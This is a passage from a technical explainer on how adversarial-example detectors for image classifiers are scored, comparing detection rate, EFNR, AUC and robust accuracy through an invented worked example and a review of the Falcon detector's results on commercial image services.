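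The number of attacks per picture also affects the error rate. In the tests where attackers knew the classifier's parameters, Zhu and colleagues attacked each picture once for every wrong label, or nine times on MNIST. When the attacker also had the keys, CW reached an error rate of 1.7%. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label the classifier gives needs only one success per picture. If the 1.7% is an average over all nine attempts, the share of pictures with at least one success could be anywhere from 1.7% to 15.3%.

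### Setting detectors to the same false positive rate

A stricter detector catches more attacks, so comparing detectors at different FPRs can reward the one that rejects more of everything. One remedy is to set each detector to the same FPR $\alpha$ and report the attacks that still succeed. If a detector accepts inputs with a suspicion score up to $t$, then

$$t_\alpha = \min\{t : \text{FPR}(t) \leq \alpha\}, \qquad \text{attack success at FPR } \alpha = \text{EFNR}(t_\alpha).$$

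Qin and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances for ordinary validation images. Their undetected rates are therefore attack success rates at an FPR of about 5%. An untargeted attack succeeds if the predicted label differs from the true one, and a targeted attack succeeds if the prediction matches the attacker's label.

Zhu and colleagues instead tuned the competing detectors so that their accuracy on ordinary images was as close as possible to that of their own system. Rejecting an ordinary image lowers this accuracy as much as mislabeling it does, so two systems with the same accuracy can have very different FPRs. In most cases, their system rejected more ordinary images than two of the others. On GTSRB its accuracy was high, and tuning Feature Squeezing to match it made that detector so lenient that its detection rate was zero. The results could be quite different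 if the detectors were compared at a fixed FPR.

Such a comparison isn't meaningful for Sun and Yang's detector on untouched watermarked images, because its FPR on those is zero at every threshold. The rule would give a threshold of zero for any $\alpha$. The comparison becomes meaningful only with recompressed images, and the owner would first have to decide how much recompression to include.

A curve avoids the choice of a single FPR. The usual curve of misses plots 1 − DR against the FPR at every threshold. In both of their papers, Qin and colleagues plot the undetected rate of targeted attacks instead:

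$$\{(\text{FPR}(t),\, 1-\text{DR}(t))\} \quad \text{or} \quad \{(\text{FPR}(t),\, R_t(t))\}.$$

When the detector accepts every input, the ordinary miss rate is 100%, but the undetected rate equals the attack's success rate. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8 levels produced the label the attacker wanted. The undetected-rate curve for those attacks would therefore start below 50% even with a useless detector.

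Papers often reduce the curve of detection rate against false positive rate (FPR) to the area under it (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. It gives equal weight to every FPR from 0% to 100%, although nobody would run a detector that rejects half of all clean images.

### Accuracy with permission to reject

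Robust accuracy with a reject option is the share of pictures that meet Tramèr's definition of safe under a single attack. With $F$ as the detector and classifier together, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{F(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } F(x_i') \in \{y_i, \text{reject}\}\}.$$

Tramèr's own version covers every alteration within the limit, so a result from one attack can only overstate the true robust accuracy.

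A reader who has only Zhu and colleagues' error rate can subtract it from 1, but the result covers only the attacked version of each picture and omits Tramèr's requirement on the original. A system that rejects every picture would therefore score 100% on this measure and zero under Tramèr's definition.

### One set of images under every measure

In this invented example, a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly. An attacker attacks each image once, aiming for a particular wrong label, and two detectors examine the same 1,000 attacked images. Each detector also rejects 50 of the clean images, a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%.

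| Classifier's label after the attack | Images | Detector A accepts | Detector B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label the attacker wanted | 600 | 90 | 30 |
| A different new label, also wrong | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Correct, as before | 260 | 20 | 220 |
| Wrong, as before | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 300 |

These counts give all the measures described above. The last row uses the lower limit given earlier, 1 − (clean error + FPR + EFNR), because the exact value would require matching each attacked image with its original.

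| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 85% | 70% | A |
| EFNR, or attack success at 5% FPR | 12% | 5% | B |
| Undetected rate, targeted | 9% | 3% | B |
| Undetected rate, untargeted, or Zhu and colleagues' error rate | 13% | 8% | B |
| Zhu and colleagues' detection rate | 86.7% | 89.7% | B |
| Share rejected among attacks that change the label | 82.9% | 92.9% | B |
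| 1 minus the error rate | 87% | 92% | B |
| Robust accuracy with a reject option | at least 78% | at least 85% | B |

Detector A rejects 150 more attacked images than B but also accepts 70 more whose label changed. Of the 300 attacked images whose label didn't change, A rejects 270 and B rejects 50. The DR counts all 270 rejections in A's favor. Zhu and colleagues' formula does too, but it ranks B higher because B accepts fewer images with wrong labels. Two papers could therefore each publish a "detection rate" for these detectors on the same images and rank them differently.

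Another threshold can reverse the order again. These invented figures extend the example to two other FPRs.

| FPR | DR of A | EFNR of A | DR of B | EFNR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 18% | 40% | 32% |
| 5% | 85% | 12% | 70% | 5% |
| 10% | 88% | 10% | 80% | 3% |

An owner who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of pictures should choose A, while one who can tolerate 5% should choose B. The curves of EFNR against FPR cross between those two rates, so a table with a single FPR would not show the crossing.

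### Falcon on six commercial services

Shen, Bi and colleagues introduced Falcon, a detector for image-recognition services that customers can reach only over the internet, in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They report that it detects about 80% of attacks at an FPR of 5% on services from Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google.

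Falcon relies on the observation that an adversarial example is often close to the boundary between two labels, so added noise changes its label more easily. One network compresses and redraws the picture, and the difference between the picture and its redrawn version determines where the noise goes. A second network sets its strength. Falcon then sends the picture to the service with and without the noise and compares the answers:

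$$\text{score} = \text{Flag} + (1 - \text{Cos}).$$

Flag is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise, and Cos measures how similar the confidence scores are. A high score leads to rejection.

The detailed results for the services range from 78% to 96% across four attacks and average 87%, so "about 80%" is a cautious summary. The results come from 100 pictures, which means that an FPR of 5% is five rejected pictures, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 1.6% to 11.3%.

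Falcon's EFNR also depends on how many of the missed attacks changed the service's answer, which Shen and colleagues don't report. The EFNR can't exceed the share of attacks missed, so it is at most 4% in the best of these tests and 22% in the worst. Shen and colleagues could calculate it without running new attacks, because Falcon already collects the service's labels for every clean and attacked picture. Comparing those labels before and after the attack would also be more practical here than using true labels, because the test pictures come from outside the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and each service has its own set of labels.

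For their laboratory tests, Shen and colleagues do report how often each attack succeeded without the detector. If $S$ is that success rate and the DR covers all attacked images, the limits used earlier for Sun and Yang's results give

$$\max(0,\, S - \text{DR}) \leq \text{EFNR} \leq \min(S,\, 1-\text{DR}).$$

If the DR covers only successful attacks, the EFNR is $S \times (1 - \text{DR})$. The paper defines its detection figure as the fraction of "adversarial examples" detected, which could mean all attacks or only successful ones. The table gives the EFNR under both readings for two attacks on a standard ImageNet classifier.

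| Attack | Success without detector | Share detected | EFNR if the share covers all attacks | EFNR if it covers only successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNIFGSM | 69.9% | 90.9% | 0% to 9.1% | 6.4% |
| DSA | 98.6% | 90.0% | 8.5% to 10.0% | 9.8% |

The ambiguity hardly matters for DSA, because nearly every attack succeeds. For VNIFGSM, almost a third of the attacks fail even without a detector, and the detector might have missed only those.

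Shen and colleagues also tested Falcon against attackers who knew how it works, though only on laboratory classifiers. One test used Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to evade detectors, on a version of Falcon trained with ten of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Falcon caught about 52% of the attacks at an FPR of 5% and 68% at 10%. A competing detector based on randomised smoothing, which queries the classifier about a thousand times per picture, caught about 57% at an FPR of 10.9%. Falcon therefore did better at a roughly equal FPR, although it would look worse if a reader compared its 5% result with the other detector's figure.

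Shen and colleagues report that Falcon had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.92 against two versions of PGD adapted to it, when each pixel could change by up to 8 levels. At an FPR of 5%, Falcon caught 52% to 70% of these attacks, depending on the dataset and the method. It caught 81% to 98% of attacks from a third version, which altered only the regions most important to the classification. The figure of about 80% for the commercial services applies only to attackers who don't know that Falcon is there.
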